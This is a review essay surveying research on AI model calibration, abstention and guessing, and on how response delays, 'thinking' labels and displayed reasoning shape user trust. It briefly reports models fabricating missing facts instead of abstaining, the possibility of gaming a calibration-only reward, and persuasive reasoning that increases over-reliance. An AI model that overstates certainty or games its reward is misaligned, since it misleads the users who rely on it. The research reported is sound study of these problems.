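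Some newer tests do penalize guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a set of factual questions on which a wrong answer scores worse than declining to answer. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't know. In the first results from Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most right answers, but Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high.

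A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee a useful assistant either, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer almost every question. In later standings from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The overall score, which runs from −100 to +100, measures both knowledge and restraint. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 on a harder version of the test from October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

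### Does reasoning improve the estimate?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that more reasoning makes a model's stated uncertainty more accurate. The paper compares six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions from six datasets and placed their confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

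Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its non-reasoning counterpart 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The count of 33 may be wrong, because the paper's main tables print identical figures for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which is probably a copying mistake.

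Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of one model's reasoning and had the model state its confidence again. With the full reasoning, its calibration error on a trivia test was 0.042. Cutting the passage where it assessed its confidence raised the error only to 0.063. Cutting the alternatives it had rejected raised the error to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150).

In one example, the model's answer was "Cleisthenes" throughout, but its confidence dropped when it considered Pericles and recovered when it ruled him out. Reasoning can therefore make a model's stated confidence more accurate even when the answer stays the same. A developer who tests deliberation notices only by checking whether the answer changes would miss this benefit, and should record the stated confidence too.

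*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It collects more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, because a fact is missing, a premise is false or nobody knows the answer. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Another language model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, judged whether each reply abstained by declining, expressing uncertainty or pointing out the problem. Two reasoning models abstained on average 24% less than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer, even when their reasoning traces had expressed doubt.

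The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Yoon and colleagues used questions that have answers and told the models to state their confidence. Kirichenko and colleagues used questions that lack a proper answer and checked whether the models raised the problem unprompted. A model could do well on the first task and badly on the second if it registers doubt but leaves it out of its reply, a failure that *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports in reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models abstained more when given instructions describing when not to answer, so at least part of the problem comes from the models' default behavior. Different starting models are unlikely to explain the conflict, since both teams included Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct among their models without long reasoning.

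Damani and colleagues challenge Yoon's result more directly, because they also asked for confidence as a number. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason, rewarding it only for right answers, and its calibration error on six unrelated datasets rose from 0.40 to 0.46. So reasoning doesn't automatically improve calibration, and the reward used to train it matters.

The two 2025 studies mostly agree that longer reasoning does not reliably improve how models handle uncertainty. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue reasoning by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more problems, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. Their results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

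Research from 2026 gives a similar picture for newer models:

- In the *ConfidenceBench* study, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort. The low-effort score varied considerably between runs, so even the first gain is uncertain.
- *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked for forecasts as ranges that should contain the true figure a given share of the time. More effort generally helped, though it made little difference to GPT-5.1. That model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave ranges that were too narrow.
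- In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), more effort produced wider ranges, but across all the reasoning models they did not contain the truth significantly more often.
- *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after solving a problem. The later figure was often better. But on logic problems, Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

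Some reasoning often produces a better estimate than none, but a user has little reason to trust "90% sure" more after a minute of "Thinking" than after ten seconds.

### Training models to state their confidence

Damani and colleagues also tried changing the reward. In their method, called RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score for that answer. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$ and a wrong one earns $-0.64$.

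Honesty is the best policy under this rule. Take an answer with a 60% chance of being right. If the model claims certainty, it can expect $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2$. If it says 60%, it can expect 0.36. In general, an honest model with a chance $p$ of being right expects

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would lack this property, because the model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score.

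The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| Reward | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
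| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding only right answers produced a model that was right 63% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37 and stated confidence that did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as expected of a model that claims near certainty every time. Adding a reward for calibration almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

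Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from extra writing. The model trained with RLCR wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, but its calibration error was still only 0.09 without that analysis. Asking the model rewarded only for right answers to write the same kind of analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The skill transfers only partly to other kinds of question. The calibration error on the other datasets was 0.21, which is far better than 0.46, but the stated confidence was still wrong by about 21 percentage points on average. On those datasets, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports the same weakness in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. After RLCR training on mathematics, its confidence was accurate on a mathematics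 test but poor on factual questions. An assistant trained this way might state its confidence in a pay calculation accurately and still be overconfident about the law on notice periods.

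## Does a pause alone make people trust an answer more?

Users can see how long an answer takes even when the assistant doesn't say how sure it is. They may judge the answer by the wait, though it is weak evidence of careful work. In the most direct test with a language model, Tan and colleagues found that answers seemed more thoughtful to people after a longer silent wait, but people did not trust them significantly more.

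The researchers randomly assigned 240 American adults to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each reply from GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. About half of the participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan. The rest did advice tasks, such as finding what was missing from a memo comparing a promotion with a new job offer. Each participant did three tasks with the same wait throughout, then rated the assistant's replies on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers left out a "Thinking" label to test whether the wait alone would affect people's judgments.

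Participants' agreement with the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant" did not change significantly with the length of the wait, averaging between 5.80 and 6.19 across the groups. Thoughtfulness ratings averaged 5.76 after waits of 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 seconds, while the rating at 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. Participants sent about the same number of prompts and copied the assistant's text about as often, whatever the wait.

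The gain in thoughtfulness between 2 and 9 seconds is fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. The gain in usefulness is less certain, because the researchers tested seven ratings. Even if waiting affected none of them, there would be up to an 18% chance of at least one result this strong. Waiting could also have a small effect on trust that the study missed, since it had only enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and ratings that start near 6 out of 7 have little room to rise.

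Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people because their typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. In the 2-second group, an overrun of less than half a second was enough to exclude someone, so that group may have lost more people than the others. The final groups were almost the same size (79, 80 and 81), but removing people after random assignment can still make groups less alike.

Many participants didn't notice the wait. Only 27% of those who waited 2 seconds for each reply reported a delay, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds. *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, an article from NYU Tandon, where three of the study's four researchers work, warns that people may place "undue trust" in slower systems. The study did not find a rise in trust, but it gives some reason for concern, since people found the delayed answers more thoughtful even though the software had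 only held them back.

### Waits in everyday use

Tan and colleagues paid participants to finish three assigned tasks, so few had a reason to give up on a slow assistant. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, studied people who were free to leave. Their main source was compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question, read the answers side by side and vote for one. On days when a model's provider was busy, its answers took longer to arrive, even though they contained no more text and visitors' questions were much the same. This let the researchers separate the effect of waiting from that of a hard question or a long answer.

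In 80,205 votes, slower answers had no detectable advantage. The estimated effect of doubling an answer's time on its chance of winning ranged from −5.4 to +1.4 percentage points. The website shows neither answer until both models have started writing, so a slow start by one model delays both answers equally, and the visible difference between them is mainly how long the writing takes. The votes therefore don't contradict Tan's result.

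Long waits did discourage people from continuing. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from very long waits. Follow-up questions were almost as common after a typical wait of 40 seconds as after 10 seconds, but 3.6 points less common in the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds. Chen and colleagues also examined 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from 2023 to 2025 and found that people were less likely to continue when replies were slow because the provider was busy. These figures measure patience more than trust, since someone can believe an answer and still not want to wait for another.

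The website also provides evidence about answers that appear almost at once. From March 2026, when a model had already answered an identical question, the website's software randomly either displayed the stored answer or had the model write a new one. Typically, a stored answer filled its half of the screen in 0.3 seconds, while a new one took 4.3 seconds and appeared gradually as the model wrote it.

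Visitors preferred answers that appeared gradually. Among the 265 texts that received votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once, excluding ties. Voters were also 12 percentage points more likely to call a text superficial, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, when it appeared all at once.

This finding comes mostly from simple questions, such as the capital of France, and the ten most frequent prompts account for 62% of the answers eligible for the random draw. Part of the penalty came from showing a stored answer next to a new one. A stored answer lost 3.0 points in its thumbs-up rate when the answer beside it was new, but only 1.4 points when both were stored. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether visitors gave credit for visible work or just found text easier to read when it appeared gradually. Their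 comparison also doesn't show that a silent pause would help, because the new answers differed from the stored ones in how the text appeared as well as in how long it took.

Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* describes a Penn State experiment with 477 people, who trusted a fake health assistant more when it typed its replies gradually, even when its claims were false. But that version also made small talk and remembered details about the user, while the instant version was flat and impersonal, so the difference in trust may have nothing to do with timing.

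### Effort or doubt?

People often rate a product more highly because they think more time or effort went into it. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic. In an experiment by Kruger and colleagues (2004), participants evaluated two paintings by the same artist. Some were told that the first took 18 hours and the second took 4, and others were told the reverse. Participants preferred whichever painting had supposedly taken longer. A user who waits for advice on a job offer may likewise think better of the advice because of the wait.

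But a slow answer can also suggest doubt. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, describe an experiment about two people who each found a wallet full of cash and kept it. One decided quickly and the other slowly. Participants judged the slower person less dishonest, apparently because hesitation suggested an inner conflict.

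HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports on research by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which participants watched humans or AI systems make decisions and estimated how confident each one was. Participants thought both were more confident when they answered quickly, even when this was not justified.

A user could take a pause to mean both that the assistant has worked hard on the answer and that it is still unsure of it. That would fit Tan's results, in which longer waits made answers seem more thoughtful but no more trustworthy. This is a guess, because Tan and colleagues did not ask participants how confident the assistant seemed.

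### Slow algorithms before modern chatbots

Efendić and colleagues published seven studies with 1,928 participants in 2020, before chatbots built on language models were in common use. In most of the studies, the adviser was a human colleague or "StatCast", a statistical algorithm that predicted outcomes such as a student's success at university or a product's sales. Participants read that a prediction had come "immediately" or "after a long pause", without sitting through the delay themselves, and then rated how accurate they thought it was.

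On the whole, participants thought that slow predictions were more accurate when they came from a colleague and slightly less accurate when they came from the algorithm. In the third study, 486 people gave these average ratings for accuracy, from 1 to 7:

| Source of the prediction | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Participants believed that both the colleague and the algorithm had put in more effort when they took longer. They took the colleague's effort as a sign of accuracy, but the algorithm's perceived effort had no relationship to its perceived accuracy. The researchers attribute this difference to beliefs about how difficult the task is. About 81% of those asked said predicting sales was difficult for a human, while 79% said it was easy for an algorithm.

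The penalty for slow algorithms was usually small. Its standardized size was 0.11, 0.14 and 0.14 in the first three studies, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Experiments 4a and 4b, which had only 100 participants each, found no significant overall penalty. In a supplementary study, participants even considered slow predictions from an algorithm of average expertise more accurate than fast ones. The main result is therefore less general than the paper's title suggests.

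The penalty did affect choices that involved money. In the final study, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each labelled at random with a time of about 1–3 seconds or 11–13 seconds. They chose three predictions and earned five pence for each correct one. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their 600 choices, compared with the roughly 50% expected if people had ignored the times. The share was higher among Americans (67.6%) than among British participants (59.3%), who knew more about the league. People may rely more on speed when they know less about the subject.

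Another study suggests that people penalise an algorithm for being slow more than they reward it for being fast. Participants rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague, again from 1 to 7. The average was 3.48 after a fast prediction and 3.90 after a slow one. A separate group told nothing about timing averaged 3.54, almost the same as after a fast prediction, but it had only 50 people, so the comparison is rough.

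The belief that predictions are easy for algorithms can explain why people gave slow algorithms no credit for effort. It does not explain why they trusted slow algorithms less than fast ones, since perceived effort did not affect how accurate an algorithm seemed. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug. People may also take it as a sign of doubt. The researchers argue that people mainly interpreted time as effort, because slow human predictions seemed more accurate, whereas doubt would have made them seem less accurate. That is good evidence about how people judge other people, but they could still interpret an algorithm's delay as doubt.

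A wait can also affect users by giving them time to think. Park and colleagues (2019) found that slower advice led people to follow good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. Tan and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that a delay can help people tell correct advice from incorrect. If so, slower advice could improve users' decisions without making them trust the algorithm more overall. But of the 140 participants in Tan's own study who noticed a delay and commented on it, only five mentioned doing something useful with the time, such as planning their next question, and all five had waited 9 seconds.

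### Why do the results differ?

Tan and Efendić both found that people saw more effort in slow answers but did not trust them more for it. In Efendić's third study, people thought that a slow algorithm had worked harder but did not consider it more accurate for that reason. Tan's participants thought that slow answers were more thoughtful but did not trust them significantly more. The results differ in that slowness usually reduced trust in Efendić's studies, while Tan found no detectable effect.

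Perceived difficulty may account for this. In studies 4a and 4b, Efendić and colleagues told participants that some predictions were easy, because nine or ten pieces of information were available, and that others were very difficult, because only one or two were. When the task was difficult, people thought slow predictions were more accurate than fast ones. When it was easy, people in one study thought slow predictions were less accurate, and in the other study speed made no difference. The effect of difficulty did not differ detectably between predictions made by a colleague and those made by an algorithm, but about 50 people judged each, so the studies could have missed a difference.

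People may be more forgiving of a slow chatbot than of a slow forecasting program if they think that advising on a career is harder for a machine than forecasting sales. This is plausible, but Tan and colleagues did not ask participants how difficult they thought the tasks were for the AI. They found no sign that the effect of waiting differed between creative tasks and advice tasks, but participants may have thought the two were similarly hard for the AI.

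A laboratory experiment with 116 students gives the difficulty explanation little support. The students received advice from an AI system after a short or long wait, on tasks that called for either quick intuition or slow reasoning. They were more willing to accept the advice after a long wait on both kinds of task. If difficulty explained the effect, the long wait might have increased acceptance only on the reasoning tasks. However, the experiment is not a direct test, because a task that is easy for a person can be hard for a machine, as recognizing images once was.

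People may also give credit for extra time when it can't help. The difficult predictions in Efendić's studies were difficult because information was missing, and running longer can't supply that information. Similarly, the woman with the job offer may give an assistant credit for pausing when all it lacked was a fact about her.

Experience with chatbots is another possible explanation. In a laboratory experiment, a simple chatbot advised 202 students on mobile phone plans, replying either instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds. The students rated its social presence, the sense of human contact in the conversation, from 1 to 7. The delay raised the average rating from 3.12 to 3.80 among students who had never used a chatbot, but lowered it from 4.25 to 3.74 among those who had. Across both groups, the intention to use the chatbot was almost the same with and without the delay (4.47 and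 4.44). Perhaps newcomers expected the pace of a chat with a person, whereas experienced users knew that chatbots of that time replied at once.

But experience with AI doesn't always make people dislike waiting. All of Tan's participants used AI assistants at least once a month, and they still rated slower answers as more thoughtful. They may have been used to assistants that take several seconds to reply, although nobody measured this.

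People's reactions to a system can also change as they use it. In another of Efendić's studies, 236 participants saw 12 football predictions, either all fast or all slow. Ratings of the slow predictions fell from 4.33 for the first to 3.96 for the last, while ratings of the fast ones stayed about the same (4.77 and 4.74). Tan's participants rated the assistant only once, after about five or six prompts, so that study can't show whether opinions of a slow assistant decline with longer use.

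Expected speed may explain more of the differences than experience does, because expectations depend on the kind of conversation as well as on past use. In spoken conversation, the gap between speakers averages less than a second. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk to nine virtual reality characters powered by a language model, with delays of 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds before each reply. People rated the characters worse as the delay grew, and found delays of more than 4 seconds harder to tolerate. Some characters filled the wait with a sound or a gesture, so the results don't isolate the effect of silence. Still, 4 seconds was a long wait in these conversations, while many of Tan's participants did not notice a 9-second wait in a text chat.

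The speed people expect can explain most of these results, but mainly after the fact. None of these experiments varied the expected wait separately from the actual wait. A researcher could do so by telling half the participants that replies usually take 2 seconds and the other half that they usually take 20 seconds, then making everyone wait 9 seconds. If expectations matter, the first group should judge the assistant slow and the second should judge it quick. The assistant should also give some wrong answers, so that the researcher can measure whether the wait makes people better or worse at rejecting them.

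## What changes when the assistant says or shows that it is thinking?

When an assistant pauses without saying why, users have to guess the reason. If it says that it is thinking or shows its reasoning, they have an explanation, but that explanation may be untrue and may persuade them to accept a wrong answer. The woman with the job offer could see only the label "Thinking", a sentence about how the assistant is preparing its reply, or several paragraphs comparing the two contracts.

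None of the experiments closest to this question compares a reply such as "I need more time" or "I am still evaluating" with an immediate answer. A direct test would give all participants the same answers, some of them wrong, and vary only whether such a notice came first. Researchers have instead studied explanations for short delays, ways to fill a longer wait, statements about a chatbot's intentions, and displayed reasoning. Users get an answer in all of these experiments, so we can learn little from them about how people respond when an assistant only asks for more time.

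### Explaining the wait

In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it gives a reason for its speed. One version of their chatbot replied in about 0.3 seconds. The other took more time the longer and more complex the reply was, for example about 3.9 seconds for a four-sentence explanation of a supernova.

Some participants saw a reason before each reply. The instant version showed "I am searching for the answer that matches your question intent most", then "in my knowledge base". The slower version showed "I am using your question as a prompt to generate the answer", then "from my latest AI model".

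The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the four combinations of speed and reason, and analysed ratings from 194 of them. Participants didn't use the chatbot themselves. They watched a recording of someone asking it three questions about astronomy, a subject the researchers chose because few participants would be able to judge the answers. Average trust, from 1 to 7, was as follows:

| | No reason given | Reason given |
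|---|---|---|
| Instant reply | 5.58 | 6.04 |
| Delayed reply | 5.91 | 5.81 |

Giving the reason raised trust in the instant chatbot by almost half a point but made no significant difference to trust in the delayed one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who know ChatGPT expect a chatbot to take time to write an answer, so a delay needs no explanation, while an instant reply makes them wonder where the answer came from. If so, "I'm working on it" adds little when the user can already see a pause.

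However, the two reasons also differ in content. Searching a knowledge base sounds like consulting a reference work, while generating an answer from an AI model does not. Each reason appeared at only one speed, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and wording. Participants rated even the slower chatbot's speed 5.65 on a scale where 7 meant "very fast", so the result may not apply to a wait that bothers people.

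The researchers also report that people trusted a chatbot that delayed without giving a reason more than one that answered instantly. But they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. In a two-sided test on the same figures, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is weak evidence against Tan's finding that a silent pause doesn't reliably change trust.

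The reasons could raise trust without being accurate. Both versions gave prewritten answers, and a formula set the length of the delay, so no AI model was generating anything while the message about the "latest AI model" was on the screen. Zhang and colleagues call these messages "justifications" because they need not describe what the software is doing. In both messages, the chatbot describes a routine process and never says that it is undecided, so neither is quite a deliberation notice.

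The wording of such a message can also backfire. In a pilot study, ten master's students ranked five styles of justification and liked detailed, first-person messages best. A humorous version, in which the chatbot compared itself to a "witty librarian" or a magician, made several of them suspicious, and one said it seemed to be "hiding something".

### Filling a longer wait

Designers can try to make a long wait feel shorter. In *Making Time Fly*, Abbas, Gadiraju and colleagues simulated two chatbots whose replies come from online workers, with delays of 8, 16 or 32 seconds. One chatbot answered factual questions and the other talked to people about stress. The 930 participants waited with either no filler or one of seven: small tasks such as labelling images, a breathing exercise, nature videos, city videos, three animated dots, a progress bar, or short remarks acknowledging the delay.

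Those short remarks, such as "let me think", are the filler most like a deliberation notice. They made an 8-second wait feel shorter and kept people engaged. The small tasks and the breathing exercise were about equally useful for 16-second waits, and the small tasks worked best for 32-second waits. A remark probably occupies people only for as long as it takes to read. This ranking is uncertain because the researchers divided participants among 48 combinations of chatbot, delay and filler, with only about 19 people in each.

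Abbas and colleagues focused on how long the wait felt and how absorbed people were, so their main results don't show whether "let me think" makes an answer more credible. A filler can make a wait more pleasant without giving the user any information about the answer. A notice that gives the expected wait is more useful because it helps the user decide whether to stay. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which customers found a chatbot more transparent and reliable when it told them the waiting time and status.

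### Five seconds of "thinking"

Some chatbots also display short statements about what they are trying to do. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 234 American adults told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had upset them. The chatbot gave one short piece of advice on each.

About two-thirds of the participants saw an animated "thinking" pane for five seconds before the advice. Some saw statements about emotional support, such as the chatbot's aim to provide "a safe and supportive environment", while others saw statements about expertise, which mentioned things like "evidence-based strategies". The remaining 77 participants saw no pane.

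The researchers instructed GPT-4o to write the statements, each a sentence or two about the chatbot's values, and used a separate instruction, the same for every group, to generate the advice. The statements therefore played no part in producing the advice and were closer to a self-introduction than to a reasoning trace.

Participants who saw the expertise statements gave the chatbot an average of 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 in the group without statements. Those who saw the emotional statements gave it 65.4, which did not differ significantly from either. Only one of the four ratings in this score measures trust, and the other three measure how well the chatbot seemed to understand the user's goals, needs and intentions. People may therefore have felt better understood without trusting the advice much more.

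The emotional statements raised perceived empathy from 45.8 to 55.6 out of 100 and warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7, although the researchers had not asked for warmer advice. Neither type of statement significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed or whether people wanted to use it again. Cox and colleagues nevertheless say the expertise version seemed competent, which matches participants' comments better than their ratings.

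The control group probably got its advice sooner. Cox and colleagues say the five-second pane appeared only when there was a statement to show, and they don't mention an equivalent pause for the other participants. The differences could therefore come from the statement, the wait or both.

Participants' comments suggest that the time mattered to at least some of them. One felt that the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully", and another said that it was "really processing before responding which gave me confidence". In Tan's study, where the wait was silent, participants also rated slower answers as more thoughtful. The words shown during the wait may have a separate effect. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Schmidmaier and colleagues in which a mental health chatbot seemed more empathetic when short reflections such as "That makes me sad" replaced the usual typing indicator.

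A thinking statement can also lead users to expect more than the answer delivers. One participant expected a "strategic, personalized response" and was disappointed to get basic advice, because "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". Others found the emotional statements patronizing or fake, and one was irritated by the wait. If the assistant tells the woman with the job offer that it is weighing every aspect of her situation, and then tells her to list the pros and cons, she may think less of the advice than if it had come without the thinking statement.

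### What displayed reasoning does to reliance

A reasoning trace gives users something to check, which a "Thinking" label does not. They might notice that the assistant has misread a figure or ignored something important. But the reasoning might also persuade them to accept the assistant's conclusion even when they have good grounds to reject it.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied people who knew something the AI did not. The 752 participants acted as hiring managers and used ten past decisions to decide whether to hire each of 40 fictional candidates. For each candidate, they first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents whenever either decision was correct.

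For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two scores, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the others in the formula that determined the correct decision. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score.

One group saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. A second group saw a paragraph of reasoning appear word by word, and a third saw three paragraphs. The spinner lasted as long as the single paragraph took to appear, so the first two groups waited equally long and the third waited longer. At 20 words a second, the paper's short example takes about 3 seconds to appear and its long example about 9.

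| | "AI is thinking" only | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant has extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Improvement in accuracy with extra score, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups followed the AI less often once they had the extra score, as they should have. But people who saw reasoning followed it in about one more decision in 25 than people who saw only the spinner, and their accuracy improved less. The amount of reasoning made little difference to how often people followed the AI. Chen and colleagues measured reliance, although they describe the higher rate among people who saw reasoning as an increase in trust.

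Neglect of the extra score may not fully explain the smaller improvements in accuracy. The researchers say that displayed reasoning modestly improved decisions when people and the AI had the same information. The groups who saw reasoning may have started at a higher level and had less room to improve. The difference in agreement is better evidence that reasoning made people hold on to the AI's recommendation.

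Every group in this experiment, including the control group, saw a "Thinking" notice, so the experiment doesn't measure the notice's effect. The researchers used a language model to turn Gemini's original trace into a short text that supported the final decision, and the other groups read that text instead of the trace. The instructions for the single-paragraph version required a clear decision and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". For the three-paragraph version, the researchers asked for a narrative that sounded as if the AI was working things out in the moment. Participants therefore read text that looked like deliberation but left out much of the doubt that real deliberation can involve.

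Still, the woman with the job offer is in much the same position as these participants. She has met her prospective manager and the assistant hasn't. If the assistant shows her three persuasive paragraphs about pay, she may give less weight to her impression of the manager, even though she knows the assistant has no information about it.

### Right and wrong answers

More agreement is a problem only if people also accept more wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged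 correctly.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
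| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw the full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and almost the same number of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of both. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning traces lead people to accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct.

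The paper also measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer, with no explanation. It was 41.9% with the full trace and lowest, at 40.9%, with arguments for and against.

These results are imprecise because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 13 or 14 points between two groups. Acceptance of right answers rose by only slightly more than that with the full trace, and no difference in acceptance of wrong answers was larger than that. The true margin of error is wider still, because each participant contributed several judgments.

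The traces seemed to help mainly when people could not check the answer themselves. On problems that participants said they did not know how to solve, those who saw the trace judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer. Participants who said they immediately knew the solution did best without any explanation, at 80.0%, although these subgroups are small.

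The two experiments' results may differ partly because of what people read. Chen's participants saw reasoning that a model had rewritten to support its decision. The closest equivalent in Palod and colleagues' experiment is the argument for the answer, which also made people accept more answers of both kinds. The full trace was raw text from DeepSeek-R1, including any false starts and second thoughts. That may have helped readers judge the quality of the answer, but the tasks were also very different, so this comparison can't show whether the text caused the difference in results.

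How helpful people found an explanation did not match how well they judged the answers. Participants said the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full trace, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

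One reason is that the answers differed. The paper's figures imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. A confusing trace may therefore be a weak warning of a wrong answer. If a company replaces it with a clear summary, users may find the product easier to understand but lose the warning.

An explanation can persuade people even when it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite, users who saw only one explanation trusted it as much when it was unfaithful as when it was genuine.

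### Does visible doubt help users catch errors?

If polished reasoning makes people less critical, reasoning that contains visible doubt might make them look more closely. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of this. The study used 400 moral scenarios, each an image and a short text, with AI reasoning that led to a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers left out an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

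The researchers also varied the tone. The hedged version used terms such as "might" and "perhaps", the confident version used terms such as "definitely" and "without doubt", and the neutral version was in between. Each of the 800 participants read one example and said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

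Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with the hedged tone, 47.0% with the neutral tone and 40.5% with the confident tone. The drop with the confident tone was statistically significant and was largest when the error was a missing step. The difference between the hedged and neutral tones could be due to chance, so the study is stronger evidence against adding confident language than for adding hedges.

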